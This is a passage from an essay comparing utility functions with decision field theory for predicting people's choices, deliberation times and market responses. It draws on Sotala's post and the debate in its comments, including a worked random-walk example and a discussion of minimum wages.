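However, Friedman and Sunder also wanted a fitted function to predict behaviour in new kinds of risky situation, and to do so better than the assumption that people will go on behaving as they have. If someone has turned down nine risky bets out of ten, an observer doesn't need a utility function to predict that she will probably turn down the next one. He would need one to predict from those bets how much fertiliser she will buy, which is the kind of prediction that failed in the farming studies.

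There is some evidence that utility models predict one person's choices between familiar kinds of gamble, and those that also account for context do slightly better. Neither these models nor the rule model has had comparable success with new kinds of decision. For those, the observer would do better to start from what the person has done in similar situations.

### Predicting how long people take

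A utility function also doesn't predict how long someone takes to choose. This was part of Kaj Sotala's case for decision field theory in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*. He quoted the philosopher Tim van Gelder's complaint that utility theories treat utilities as fixed and don't explain hesitation or how deliberation time relates to what people choose.

In the earlier example of decision field theory, a person chooses between options A and B as her attention moves between two events. One has a probability of 0.6 and favours A, while the other has a probability of 0.4 and favours B by the same amount.

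In a simplified version, each thought moves her preference one step, towards A with probability 0.6 or towards B with probability 0.4. She chooses when one option has a large enough lead. If a lead of k steps is enough, the probability that she chooses A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)ᵏ)

| Lead she waits for | Chance of choosing A | Average number of thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 60% | 1 |
| 3 steps | 77% | 8 |
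| 10 steps | 98% | 48 |

An ordinary utility model that allows for mistakes can match any of these percentages if the observer adjusts how reliable he assumes the agent is. But the model can't predict that the person who chooses A 98% of the time will also take about six times as long as the one who chooses it 77% of the time.

The theory also predicts when habits will prevail. Suppose past experience has left her two steps closer to B before she starts thinking. She chooses B 63% of the time if she is in a hurry and waits for a lead of only three steps, but only 4% of the time if she waits for a lead of ten. An observer could test this by varying people's time limits while keeping the payoffs and probabilities the same.

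Decision field theory keeps a value for each payoff, so it adds a decision rule to a utility function instead of replacing it. Sotala thought even this didn't move far enough from utility functions, because the values people put on outcomes also change over time. He said he had come across the theory two days earlier and couldn't vouch for how good it was. One commenter objected that its tests seemed to come from artificial laboratory tasks and doubted that it would predict everyday behaviour well enough to justify its complexity. The comparisons on choices13k don't settle whether it would, since they score predictions of what people chose and not how long they took. Predicting decision times requires some model of the decision process, but decision field theory might not be the best one.

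### Predicting a market

The same commenter preferred the simple utility functions that economists use to predict that people will buy less of something when its price rises. He added that rent caps cause shortages and that subsidising buyers pushes up prices. He presented these as established facts, without data.

His critic replied that the prediction about prices is trivial. It is useful, but people don't have to maximise anything for it to be true. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each have £100 to spend on bread and cheese, and each picks at random what share to spend on bread. On average they spend half. At £5 a loaf, they buy about 10,000 loaves in total, and at £10 they buy about 5,000, because the same money buys half as many loaves.

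Correct predictions about the direction of a market are therefore weak evidence that utility functions describe the people in it. They fit better with Friedman and Sunder's recommendation to pay more attention to people's opportunities, which are often observable, and less to unobservable utility curves.

Utility functions may add more when the observer wants to know how large a response will be, or what people will buy instead. The random shoppers spend the same amount on cheese whatever bread costs. If real shoppers switch from bread to cheese when bread gets more expensive, a utility function fitted to their past purchases can represent how readily they switch, and the observer can use it to predict what they will buy at other prices. A rule such as "buy whichever is cheaper" might predict the switch too. Nobody in the debate on Sotala's post compares the two approaches.

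A simple utility assumption is easy to use and reasonable for predicting the direction of a market response, and a detailed model of how each person decides would probably add little. The prediction can still fail if the observer gets the market wrong. The commenter also claimed that minimum wages increase unemployment, as a simple model of supply and demand predicts. His critic said that this ignored many other factors and lacked evidence, and someone else pointed out that about half of economists wanted to keep or raise the minimum wage. If a town has only one large employer, for instance, that employer may be holding wages down by hiring fewer people than it would if it had competitors. A moderate minimum wage could then increase employment. To predict the effect, an observer would need to know how many employers compete for workers, which he can't learn from the workers' utility functions.
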